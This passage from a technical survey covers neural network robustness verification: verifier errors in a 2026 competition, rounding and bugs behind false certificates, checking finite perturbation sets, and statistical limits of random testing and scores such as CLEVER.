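The team ran five verifiers on 225 robust problems. Several reported counterexamples that could not exist, often because they allowed small numerical tolerances. These errors make a network look less robust than it is. Several verifiers made such errors on boxes that reached 99.9 per cent of the way to the nearest real counterexample. The labels for these boxes are a little less certain than the others because they depend on an optimisation program that also rounds.

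When the team instead made the boxes large enough to contain counterexamples, one popular verifier reported false proofs. The cause was a bug in how it handled conditions joined by "or". In a ten-class problem, a counterexample is an input that the network assigns to the first wrong class, or the second, and so on, so a proof has to rule out all nine. The verifier's developers have since fixed the bug.

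### Errors in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues also published the number of incorrect results for each verifier in the main track. The five verifiers missing from this table, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none.

| Verifier | Incorrect results, or missing counterexamples | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
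| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

The published totals combine false proofs with cases in which a verifier reported that a network fails but did not supply a valid counterexample, without separating them. David Shriver partly blames the errors of Agate, his unfinished verifier, on a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. The results are consistent with this, since Agate got credit for no counterexamples. Of the 1,135 errors, 801 come from one set of problems, the small text classifier described in the previous section.

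The totals can also be too low, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer and penalise a proof only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, searches for the lowest and highest outputs by sampling and optimisation, and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results high-confidence but unsound, but the organisers credited it with 204 proofs and recorded only two errors. A low error count is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is sound.

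Before the organisers changed their counterexample checks in 2026, they accepted counterexamples that violated the stated conditions by no more than a small tolerance, which could in effect enlarge the perturbation set. Suppose each pixel of the four-pixel image can move by up to 0.2999. The smallest margin is then 0.0002, so the toy classifier is robust. If the checker allows an extra 0.001 per pixel, a verifier can submit an image with a margin of −0.0018 as a counterexample. A proof of robustness and this counterexample could then both count as correct.

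Under the new rule, the submitted input must lie exactly in the set. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running neural networks. If the output violates the property with no tolerance, the counterexample is correct and overrules any proof from another verifier. If the output violates the property only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the counterexample does not overrule other verifiers' proofs.

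Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds. A proof that is correct for the ideal network could therefore be overruled by a counterexample that exists only in rounded arithmetic. The rule makes the outcome reproducible, but borderline cases still depend on which program the organisers chose.

### Remedies and their costs

Outward rounding deals with errors in the verifier's own calculation. When Jin and colleagues used it to compute the radii for randomly generated linear classifiers, the success rate of their attacks fell to zero. Outward rounding takes extra computation and makes the bounds slightly looser. It also takes some care to implement on fast hardware. PyRAT's developers promise floating-point soundness only when it runs on a CPU, and they entered it in the competition on a machine with a GPU.

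To cover rounding in the network as well, Murray adds a safety allowance to the Lipschitz method. The usual condition for an ℓ2 ball of radius r, m(x) > Kr with K as the margin's Lipschitz constant, becomes

m(x) > Kr + E₁ + E₂,

where E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the centre and E₂ bounds it everywhere in the ball. Unlike a fixed allowance, these bounds depend on the network's weights and on the size of the input. They assume that the program rounds each operation to the nearest representable number. A 64-bit run of the same network before deployment can make them tighter.

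The table shows the effect on certified accuracy for six 32-bit networks. HIGGS is a dataset of particle-physics measurements, and the two EMNIST datasets contain handwritten letters and digits.

| Data | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With a 64-bit run as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
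| HIGGS | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

Certified accuracy falls only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where it drops by more than half without the 64-bit run. CIFAR-10 images contain more numbers, which makes the input large compared with the radius, and the bounds on rounding error grow with the size of the input. The architecture does not explain the drop, since the network for 62-class EMNIST has the same architecture and loses less than one percentage point. The method takes a few milliseconds per input on a laptop, but it certified no inputs with 16-bit arithmetic, which many large models use.

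Neither remedy protects against bugs. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found several in an earlier Lipschitz-based certifier. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a digit classifier and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The certifier then computed Lipschitz constants that were far too small and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42 per cent at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but the team found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. The certifier also certified any input that gave every class an equal score, even though the slightest change could break the tie.

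Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic proof checker. They used the checker to prove that the code issues a certificate only when the ideal network is robust. The program avoids rounding by calculating with exact fractions, which is slow. Computing the constant for one layer of a CIFAR-10 network took tens of hours, although this has to be done only once per network. The team also estimates that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it.

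Even this certifier can issue false certificates for a deployed network, because its proof assumes the network calculates without rounding. Murray fooled it by adding a million to each neuron. Murray has since used a proof checker to confirm the theory behind the adjusted certificates, but the Python program that computes them has no machine-checked proof.

A verifier's mathematics is easier to check than all its code. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) describes ProveSound, which checks the mathematics automatically. A developer writes the verifier's rules in a concise specialised language, and a logic solver checks that they are valid for networks of any architecture. For example, it can check that the upper line in a linear relaxation never falls below the ReLU. The rules of DeepPoly, one of the verifiers that Szász's team tested,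 fit in about 20 lines. ProveSound would not detect a bug in the separate program that carries out the rules.

A verifier could also write out its proof so that an independent program can check it. For the two-neuron network in the previous section, the proof could list the three cases produced by the splits, with a lower bound of 1.5 on the margin in each. The checker would confirm that the cases cover the whole box and recalculate the bounds. Users would then have to trust only the checker, which is much simpler than the verifier. However, the proof can be very long, because a verifier may split a hard problem into a very large number of cases and the proof must include them all. Ladner and colleagues name compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. A checked proof would still apply only to the ideal network unless it took rounding into account.

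### How often these errors matter

Rounding seems to matter very rarely for networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray searched within the standard radius of every certified test image, on three normally trained image classifiers, for an image that the 32-bit network classified differently, and found none. A broader search did find false certificates, but only at radii of about 0.000002 or less, at least 70,000 times smaller than the standard ones. These searches do not prove that the certificates at the standard radii are correct, but most certified images have a margin much larger than the rounding error.

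Bugs are probably a greater risk than rounding, but their frequency is harder to estimate. The competition figures combine bugs with missing counterexamples and differ enormously between verifiers. Running two unrelated verifiers on the same problem is an easy precaution against bugs, but it does not help against rounding if both assume an ideal network, as all eight verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested did.

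A badly chosen set is a more common problem, because it does not require a bug, an attacker or a margin close to zero. Even with exact arithmetic, the verifier would miss the toy classifier's mistake on the shifted stroke, which lies outside the box. For a network that its owner trained, the choice of set therefore deserves much more attention than rounding. Rounding matters more when the network comes from someone else, because its author can choose weights that make a verifier issue false certificates.

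## When does checking a finite list of perturbations prove robustness?

Running a network on every entry of a list proves robustness if the list is the whole perturbation set. The smallest margin on the list is then the exact worst-case margin. If the tester runs the deployed program on the same hardware with the same settings, the result also accounts for rounding.

If the list is only a sample from a larger set of perturbations, checking it is a kind of attack, so it can disprove robustness over that set but not prove it. In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) point out a similar gap in the usual way of testing classifiers, where proofs for the balls around a list of test images give no guarantee for the balls around other images.

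### Corners and grids

A network can give the right answer at every point on a finite list and still fail between those points. Suppose a network has a single input x, which ranges from −1 to 1, and fails only when x is strictly between 0.312 and 0.322. It gives the right answer at all 21 points of a grid with step 0.1, including both endpoints, because the grid point nearest the failures is 0.3.

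Two neurons are enough to build such a network:

m(x) = ReLU(x − 0.317) + ReLU(0.317 − x) − 0.005.

At least one of the two ReLUs is always zero, and their sum is the distance from x to 0.317. The margin is 1.312 at the left endpoint, 0.678 at the right endpoint and 0.012 at the grid point 0.3, but it falls to −0.005 at 0.317. Nothing in the endpoint values hints at the failure. (Random inputs, the subject of the next section, would hit it about once in 200 tries.)

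Checking the corners of a box is enough to prove robustness if the margin is linear in the input. Each coordinate then affects the margin independently of the others, so the margin is lowest when every coordinate is at the end of its interval that lowers it. The signs of the weights identify this corner, so only that corner needs checking. For a linear classifier with ten classes, the margin is the smallest of nine linear differences, one for each wrong class, so nine corners are enough.

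Checking the corners is also enough if the margin is concave, which means that its value at a weighted average of points is never below the same weighted average of its values at those points. Every point in a box is a weighted average of the corners, so the margin inside the box cannot fall below its lowest value at a corner. The two-neuron network used earlier to compare verification methods has a concave margin, m = 3.5 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2). At the four corners of the box, the margin is 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5. Four runs of the network are therefore enough to prove that the minimum is 1.5, whereas the linear bounds could establish this only after splitting the problem into cases.

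The network with the hidden failure adds its ReLUs instead of subtracting them, so its margin is convex and reaches its lowest point in the interior. A general ReLU network adds some and subtracts others over many layers, and its margin is neither concave nor convex. The box still divides into regions where no ReLU switches between zero and its input, and the margin is linear within each region. The minimum therefore lies at a corner of one of these regions, such as the point 0.317, where two regions meet. Checking every region's corners would prove robustness, but there can be exponentially many regions, which branch and bound is meant to discard in groups.

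Even where checking the corners of the box is sufficient, there may be too many to check. A box in 784 dimensions, such as one around an MNIST digit, has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. The logic-puzzle networks in VNN-COMP 2026 are a deliberate example of this problem. Ladner and colleagues explain that one output of each network evaluates the puzzle, while another rejects any input whose values are not all exactly 0 or 1. Only corners can therefore be counterexamples, so checking every corner would settle the problem, but with 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ corners.

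A grid can become a proof if something limits how far the margin can fall between its points. Suppose the grid includes the sides of the box and has spacing h in every coordinate. No point in the box is then more than h/2 from the grid in ℓ∞ distance. If g is the smallest margin on the grid and K is the margin's Lipschitz constant for that distance, then

min m(x′) ≥ g − Kh/2.

The network is robust if g is greater than Kh/2, or equivalently if the spacing h is less than 2g/K. In the example, K is 1 and h is 0.1, so g would have to exceed 0.05. But g is only 0.012, so the grid doesn't prove robustness, which is correct because the network fails between the tested points. If the constant in the network were +0.1 instead of −0.005, g would be 0.117, and the 21 runs would prove that the margin is at least 0.067 everywhere (the true minimum would be 0.1). The proof needs a K that is valid for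 the whole box. An estimate based on the slopes at the tested points would miss a steep drop between them.

The number of points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 21 values per input, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks in the competition, which have five inputs, need 21⁵ runs. That is about four million, which is feasible. An MNIST digit would need about 10¹⁰³⁷. A coarser grid has fewer points but needs a larger margin at each one. If the grid is a single point at the centre of the box, the method becomes the ordinary Lipschitz certificate.

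### Word substitutions

For text, the perturbation set is often a finite list. Suppose a film review has 20 words, each with five permitted replacements. If an attacker can replace at most two words, there are 4,851 versions, including the original, and a computer can run a classifier on all of them. If the attacker can replace any number of words, there are 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. Checking them all at a million versions a second would take more than a century.

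In 2019, two groups enclosed such lists in continuous sets. Text classifiers represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) uses intervals to bound the vectors of each word and its permitted replacements, then uses interval bound propagation to bound the classifier's output. The resulting box contains every permitted combination of words, so one calculation replaces all 3.7 × 10¹⁵ runs. As with image classifiers, certified training makes the bounds much tighter.

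The box also contains vectors that belong to no permitted word. If a word and its two replacements have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the smallest box around them is a square that includes (1, 1). A neuron that adds the two numbers reaches 2 at that corner, although it never exceeds 1 on the actual words. The convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the three points, is tighter, and here it is a triangle. A linear function reaches its maximum and minimum over a convex hull at one of the original points, so the neuron's maximum over the triangle is exactly 1. Later layers are not linear in the input, so even the hull can give a loose bound for them.

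Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, used a simplex, the counterpart of a triangle in higher dimensions, to enclose all the texts an attacker could produce with a limited number of character or synonym substitutions. Sharing calculations between entries also saves work. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, describe a 2021 method for networks that read text in order. It stores the network's internal state after each opening sequence of words and reuses it for every version that starts with those words.

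These early methods worked on networks with roughly 100,000 parameters. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), interval bounds widen exponentially with depth, so they become useless for much deeper models such as BERT, a language model from 2018. The paper's own method, which uses random smoothing, certified 76.45 per cent of IMDB film reviews and 90.58 per cent of Yelp business reviews against word substitutions. In the survey by Casadio and colleagues, all certificates for networks with 100 million parameters or more use random noise. These certificates hold with high confidence, whereas the interval proofs are certain.

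All these certificates depend on the table of permitted replacements. Casadio and colleagues note that changing "good" to "best" can alter whether one sentence follows from another. A table that allows this replacement may therefore require the network to give a wrong answer. A table of single-word replacements also leaves out any paraphrase that changes the order or number of words.

### Few-pixel changes

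If an attacker can give up to t pixels any brightness, the possible perturbations form a finite list of continuous boxes, one for each choice of t pixels. The network is robust to these attacks if a verifier certifies every box. An MNIST digit has 306,936 boxes for two pixels and about 80 million for three. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2026), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, consider this approach infeasible for more than two pixels.

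The union of all these boxes is an ℓ0 ball, since the ℓ0 distance counts how many pixels differ. Unlike the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls, it is not convex. If an image has two black pixels and the attacker can change one, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are in the ball, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), is not, because both pixels have changed. If the attacker can choose any pixel, the smallest box around the ball contains every possible image. No useful classifier gives all of them the same answer, so none can be proven robust over this box.

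Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen described the convex hull exactly. It consists of all images within the permitted brightness range whose pixel changes add up to at most t, where each change is measured as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction.

Bounding a linear function over the hull is easy because the bound depends only on the t most damaging pixels. Suppose a linear margin starts at 1 and the attacker can change three pixels. One pixel can lower the margin by 0.4, and each of the other 783 can lower it by 0.1.

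| Set used for the bound | Largest possible fall | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 ball or its convex hull | 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Hull without the limits on brightness | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Smallest box around the ball | 0.4 + 783 × 0.1 = 78.7 | −77.7 |

The set in the middle row has almost the same volume as the hull when there are many pixels, but it lets the most damaging pixel change by three times its full range. A set's shape can therefore matter more than its volume.

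Even the exact hull is not enough for most real networks, because the bounds loosen in later layers. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested eight image classifiers on up to 100 images each, allowing only one pixel to change. On one MNIST network, their bounds certified 94 of the 97 images known to be robust. On another they certified 36 of 95, and on the largest MNIST network none of 94. They certified no images on the three networks for clothing images and colour photographs.

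A complete verifier called CoVerD gets round this by checking groups of pixels that are larger than the attacker's limit but much smaller than the image. Suppose an image has seven pixels and the attacker can change two. There are 21 pairs, but seven groups of three contain them all:

123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347, 356.

If the network is robust when all three pixels in a group vary freely, it is also robust for each pair within the group. Seven proofs for groups can therefore replace 21 proofs for pairs. If the proof fails for a group, CoVerD splits the group into smaller ones, because the network may fail only when all three pixels are changed, which the attacker cannot do.

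The convex hull makes the larger groups easier to certify because the verifier no longer has to let every pixel in a group change at once. This made verification between 1.24 and 7.07 times faster on CoVerD's hardest robust cases, which included MNIST digits where any six pixels could change. There are about 3 × 10¹⁴ such sets of six pixels. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen note that replacing up to t words in a sentence is a mathematically similar problem, with a word's vector in place of a pixel.

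### Paraphrases and the safeNLP benchmark

Nobody can list every way to ask "Are you a robot?". Casadio and colleagues built safeNLP, the benchmark that supplies the small text classifiers in VNN-COMP, by generating some rewordings and enclosing them in a continuous set. They vary a question such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" by adding typing errors, dropping or repeating words, and changing the word order. They also use the chatbot Vicuna to rephrase it.

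The perturbation set is a hyper-rectangle, the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the variants. Its sides usually differ in length. Each embedding is a list of 30 numbers that the classifier reads. A second dataset has medical queries instead of robot questions. The competition included 1,080 of these problems, each with a 20-second limit.

The rectangle contains infinitely many points, and Casadio and colleagues acknowledge that usually only a tiny fraction of them correspond to valid sentences. For example, a sentence and six variants give seven points, whose convex hull spans at most six dimensions and so has no volume in a 30-dimensional space. The rectangle around those points normally does have volume, and it has about a billion corners. They use rectangles because computing exact hulls takes too long in high dimensions, and they reduce the extra space by rotating the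 coordinate axes to fit the data.

The extra points in the rectangle can prevent a proof, because a counterexample may be a vector that no sentence produces. A user could not trigger that mistake. Tighter shapes help. On one medical classifier, the verifier CORA certified 29.10 per cent of the rotated rectangles and 55.73 per cent of the corresponding zonotopes.

Casadio and colleagues estimated what the rectangles leave out by generating new variants of the same sentences and counting how many fell inside any of the sets. They compared the rectangles with small cubes drawn around each original sentence without regard to meaning. The certified shares in this table come from running the verifier ERAN, which uses bounds without branching, on ordinarily trained classifiers.

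| Set around each sentence | Robot questions: sets certified | Robot questions: new variants inside | Medical queries: sets certified | Medical queries: new variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, radius 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cube, radius 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Rectangle around generated variants | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The smallest cubes have by far the best verification results, but they are almost useless because they contain only 10 of the 11,209 new medical variants. The rectangles do better than the larger cubes but still exclude more than half of the new robot questions and more than 70 per cent of the new medical queries.

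The share of new variants that a proof covers is probably lower still, because the table counts variants in all the rectangles, including those that ERAN could not certify. With training aimed at the rectangles and a more exact verifier, Marabou, the certified share rose to 45.12 per cent for robot questions and 82.24 per cent for medical queries. The new variants also came from the same original sentences and partly from the same editing rules, so questions from real users are likely to differ more and fall outside the rectangles more often.

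Some of the generated variants do not belong in the set. Two people checked a sample of Vicuna's rewordings of sentences from the robot dataset. One judged that 20 per cent no longer had the right label and the other judged that 24 per cent did not, though they often disagreed about which ones. One original is a question to the chatbot about feeling emotions: "does that make you a computer or an actual human?" The rewording asks whether a computer that can feel is a machine or a person, which is no longer a question about the chatbot. A certificate for a rectangle containing both would prove that the classifier gets the rewording wrong. The mistake is fairly harmless here, because its only effect would be that the chatbot discloses it is a machine when nobody had asked.

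## What does random testing say about the worst case?

Random testing draws perturbations from a probability distribution and counts how often the network fails. The count gives a statistical guarantee, a bound at a stated confidence level on the probability that another draw from the same distribution makes the network fail.

### Bounds on the failure rate

Suppose that each draw causes a failure with probability p. The probability that n independent draws all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If none of them fails, the tester can reject every value of p for which such a clean result would have had a probability below 5 per cent. The remaining values satisfy

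p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

A thousand draws without a failure therefore bound the failure rate at 0.30 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and a million lower that bound to 0.0003 per cent. The one-input network in the previous section, which passes at all 21 grid points but fails between 0.312 and 0.322, fails on 0.5 per cent of uniform draws. Two hundred draws would miss the failure 37 per cent of the time, and a 95 per cent chance of finding it requires 598 draws.

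Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method gives a range for p after any number of failures. The upper limit is the value of p at which there would be a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer, and the lower limit is the value at which there would be the same chance of seeing that number or more. For three failures in 1,000 draws, the range is about 0.06 to 0.87 per cent. For no failures, the upper limit is 0.37 per cent instead of 0.30, because a two-sided range allows only a 2.5 per cent chance of error on each side.

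Wilks' rule, from 1941, needs no pass mark. The probability that n draws all have margins above the lowest 5 per cent of the distribution is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5 per cent at n = 59. After 59 draws, a tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of further draws would have a higher margin than the lowest one observed. *Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error* (Roy, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes how nuclear engineers use the rule in safety analysis. They run a computer model 59 times with random inputs and treat the largest result as a limit.

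The scenario approach, which Calafiore and Campi introduced for control design in 2006, extends this reasoning to designs with several adjustable numbers. A designer draws n random scenarios and finds the best design that works in all of them. The aim is to bound the probability that this design fails in a new scenario. If the design has d adjustable numbers and the problem is convex (roughly, averaging two acceptable designs gives another acceptable one), the chance that the failure probability exceeds ε is at most

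Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where i runs from 0 to d − 1.

With one adjustable number, the sum is (1 − ε)ⁿ, as in Wilks' rule, and a 95 per cent guarantee at 95 per cent confidence takes 59 draws. With two adjustable numbers, such as the lower and upper ends of an interval, the same guarantee takes 93 draws.

The first three bounds require no knowledge of the network, but they do require independent draws from the distribution the network will face in use. If a tester draws uniformly from a box, a bound of 0.3 per cent limits the share of the box's volume on which the network fails. A faulty camera might produce changes only from that 0.3 per cent, and then every picture could cause a failure. The confidence also applies to one test at a time. A tester who calculates separate 95 per cent bounds for 10,000 images should expect up to 500 of the bounds to be false.

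### Rare failures can be severe

A limit on how often a network fails does not limit how badly it fails. Suppose a second network has the same margin as the one-input network, except that the margin between 0.312 and 0.322 falls to −1,000 instead of −0.005. Both networks fail on 0.5 per cent of draws, and any test that misses the interval gives identical results for the two. Severity matters when a network predicts a quantity such as pressure, although for a classifier one wrong answer may be as bad as another. The bound also cannot show that a network has no failures, because 3/n never reaches zero.

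Random draws are especially unlikely to come near the worst case when a box has many dimensions. Suppose a digit classifier has a linear margin with weights of equal magnitude on all 784 pixels, and each pixel varies independently and uniformly within its interval. Every change lowers the margin at the worst corner, but in a random draw some changes raise it, so most of the effect cancels. The margin at the worst corner is √(3 × 784), or about 48.5, standard deviations below the average. The lowest margin in 1,000 draws is typically about 3.2 standard deviations below the average, and the lowest in a million is about 4.9 below.

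For N random draws from a D-dimensional box, the worst case is roughly √(3D/(2 ln N)) times as far from the average as the worst draw. Roy and colleagues offer this formula as intuition only, since real networks are not linear. The ratio grows with the number of dimensions and falls very slowly with more draws. For 32 dimensions, it is 3.0 with 200 draws and 2.6 with 1,000.

### Random devices against a targeted search

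Roy and colleagues measured the gap in a simulation of optical hardware. Their networks are Fourier neural operators, which learn to predict the solutions of physical equations, such as those for fluid flow. In each of a network's four layers, simulated lenses and masks do part of the calculation with light. Each layer has eight physical properties, such as the alignment of a mask or the blur between neighbouring pixels, that a manufacturer can control only to within a tolerance. Together these tolerances form a 32-dimensional box, and every point in the box represents a device that meets the specification. The perturbations therefore change the hardware and leave the network's inputs the same.

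The team trained 120 models, one for each combination of four tasks, six training methods and five random starting points. For each model, they compared random devices with the worst device found by a targeted search. The search combined evolutionary methods, gradient steps and checks of the box's corners, and evaluated 16,256 devices. The team used 64 test cases to select the worst device, then measured its error on the remaining cases. For the comparisons with 200 and 1,000 random devices, they took the largest error directly from those remaining cases, which favoured random testing.

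| Random devices | Models | Error of the searched device divided by the random device's |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 200 uniform draws | 120 | 1.08–3.10 |
| Worst of 1,000 uniform draws | 120 | 1.06–2.71 |
| 16,256 uniform draws | 24 | 1.21–2.26 |
| 16,256 evenly spread (Sobol') points | 24 | 1.19–2.16 |
| 16,256 random corners | 24 | 1.00–1.90 |
| 100,000 uniform draws | 4 | 1.45–2.12 |

For all 120 models, the search found a device with a larger error than any of the 1,000 random ones. The median ratio of the error on the searched device to the largest random error was 1.79 for 200 draws and 1.63 for 1,000. One group of heat-exchanger models had an average error of 0.35 per cent with ideal settings, 0.44 per cent on the worst of 200 random devices and 1.18 per cent on the searched device.

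The devices found by the search are rare under uniform sampling. None of the 1,000 random draws for each model reached the error found by the search, so the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the probability that a draw does so is 0.37 per cent for each model, or 0.78 per cent if the limit must hold for all 120 models at once. For the four models with 100,000 draws, the limit is 0.0037 per cent.

Random testing still fell short of the search when given the same budget. Random corners did better than uniform draws and came within 10 per cent of the error found by the search in 8 of the 24 models, including all four whose training had not varied the 32 properties. But for four of the five heat-exchanger models whose training had varied them, the search found an error 1.52 to 1.90 times as large as random corners did. The rows with different numbers of models are not directly comparable.

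One reason is that the worst devices were often not at corners. On three of the tasks, the devices the search found for several models had almost perfect alignment and the least blur the box allowed, but the poorest contrast. The networks may have adapted to the imperfections they met in training, though the team did not test this explanation. Testing only the most degraded devices would have missed these failures.

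The search did not always find an error as large as random testing did. Each device has random manufacturing errors in addition to the 32 tolerances, and the main comparison used one fixed draw of these. When the team repeated it with 20 fresh draws and added detector noise, the searched settings produced an error at least as large as the worst of 200 random devices in 116 of the 120 models. In the other four, the ratio of the searched error to the worst random error fell as low as 0.67. All four predict flow in a closed cavity and had extra training on a mixture of random and searched devices. For them, the random manufacturing errors mattered as much as the tolerances. This type of training also gave the lowest searched error in all 20 combinations of task and starting point, so the search fell short of random testing only in some of the models trained to withstand it.

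Random testing can also miss errors that exceed a practical threshold. The team ran a separate search for the largest error in the heat exchanger's average pressure. For 11 models, none of the 1,000 random devices had an error above 1 per cent, but the device found by the search did. These models also passed Wilks' test, and this result was correct because the test concerns the 95th percentile and errors above 1 per cent were much rarer than 1 in 20.

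The team did not build or measure a device, and it chose typical tolerances instead of measuring those of a real product. Uniform sampling also does not describe how manufacturing errors arise. When the team made corresponding properties equal across layers, which reduced the box to eight dimensions, the gap over 200 draws shrank to 1.07–1.44. This fits the cancellation argument, although the change also altered which devices were possible.

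The search gives only a lower bound on the worst error, so the true gap may be larger than these ratios. The team also tried to calculate an upper bound for two models. When they shrank the box to half a per cent of its width in each dimension, the upper bound came within 9 per cent of the largest error found. For the full-size box, it was at least 600 million times too large.

### Steering the samples towards failure

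Plain random testing needs about a billion draws to find a failure with a probability of one in a billion. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, reduce the number with multi-level splitting, a method that physicists developed around 1950 to study particles passing through shields. It expresses a small probability as a product of larger ones:

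P(m ≤ 0) = P(m ≤ L₁) × P(m ≤ L₂, given m ≤ L₁) × … × P(m ≤ 0, given m ≤ Lₖ).

The program draws, say, 10,000 perturbations and sets a margin level L₁ so that a tenth of them have margins at or below it. It keeps only that tenth and copies them until there are 10,000 again. It moves each copy by a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the margin above L₁. Once the copies have spread out, it sets L₂ in the same way and repeats the process until the level reaches zero.

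On the one-input network, the first round keeps the points within 0.1 of 0.317, and the second keeps those within 0.01. Half of these fail, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005, which is the correct probability.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verifiers had already shown that 172 of these had counterexamples. Splitting found a counterexample for all 172, typically in about three seconds. Plain random testing used ten billion draws and about three minutes per property, and missed eight of the 172. Splitting also worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters, taking 5 to 15 minutes per estimate.

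The method can also show how robustness changes at radii a certificate doesn't cover. The team tracked a digit classifier during certified training for a radius of 0.1. Its failure probability fell at radius 0.2, but at radius 0.3 it began to rise after about 20 passes through the data. The certification method ran out of memory at both larger radii.

A counterexample found by splitting proves that a failure exists, but an estimate of zero doesn't prove that there are none, because the program stops and returns zero once its estimate falls below a preset threshold. The estimate can also be biased if the copies do not spread out properly between rounds. The method relies on the margin falling gradually towards a failure. If the failures lie in a small region surrounded by high margins, the early rounds will probably discard every draw near it.

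### Extrapolating beyond the sample

Extreme-value theory describes how the largest value in a sample grows with the number of draws. Some methods use it to estimate a maximum that the sample never reached.

The best-known example is CLEVER, a robustness score from 2018. A Lipschitz certificate divides the margin at the original input by a constant K, the steepest rate at which the margin can change nearby. To estimate K, CLEVER measures the slope at batches of random points and keeps the steepest slope from each batch. It then fits a reversed Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to these values and uses that upper end as K. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used 100 batches of 200 points in one experiment.

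Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample adds a step that rounds each input value to one of 255 levels before a fragile network processes it. The output is then flat almost everywhere and jumps between levels. Random points almost never land on a jump, so CLEVER measures slopes of zero and rates the network as highly robust. But the rounding barely changes the network's behaviour, so an attacker can still fool it with small changes.

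CLEVER formally applies only to functions without jumps, but Goodfellow shows that very steep ramps have the same effect as jumps. The narrower the ramps, the less likely a sample is to land on one. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a network's slopes are not a useful guide to its weaknesses. Gradient masking also defeats attacks that follow the slopes, so a network can look robust when tested with either the attack or the CLEVER score.

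Weng and colleagues, who include CLEVER's creators, reply that the score is for designers who know how their network processes its input. A designer can ignore the rounding step when calculating slopes, because rounding changes the values only slightly. When they tested this on a 121-layer image classifier, the average score, an ℓ2 distance to the runner-up class, was 0.142 without rounding and 0.102 with it, so rounding no longer made the network look safer. Both scores were below 0.206, the average distance at which an attack succeeded on the original network.

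The reply deals with a masking step that the designer knows about, but it does not help if training has produced steep ramps within the network's own weights, because there is then no separate step to ignore. The CLEVER score does not show whether this has happened. Even a score below the attack distance could be too high, since the attack may not have found the closest input that the network misclassifies.

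*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* introduces PT-LiRPA, which uses random samples inside a verifier. A verifier based on linear bounds needs an interval for the input of each ReLU, and a wide interval makes those bounds loose. PT-LiRPA runs the network on random points from the input box and takes each neuron's interval from the lowest and highest values observed there. In a small example with two hidden layers, the true minimum output is −33.0. CROWN gives a lower bound of −42.0, which the sampled intervals raise to −34.4.

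Using sampled intervals sacrifices soundness, because a sampled interval can never be wider than the true one and is usually narrower. Suppose a neuron's input ranges from −2 to 2 but the samples range only from −1.8 to 1.8. The upper line is then (z + 1.8)/2, which equals 1.9 at z = 2, below the ReLU's output of 2. A bound that relies on this line could be false.

PT-LiRPA first uses Wilks' rule to bound the share of the box where such errors occur. It applies the formula for one sampled limit to an interval with two sampled ends, which overstates the confidence. With 59 draws, the confidence of covering at least 95 per cent of the box is about 80 per cent, rather than the 95 per cent given by the one-limit formula.

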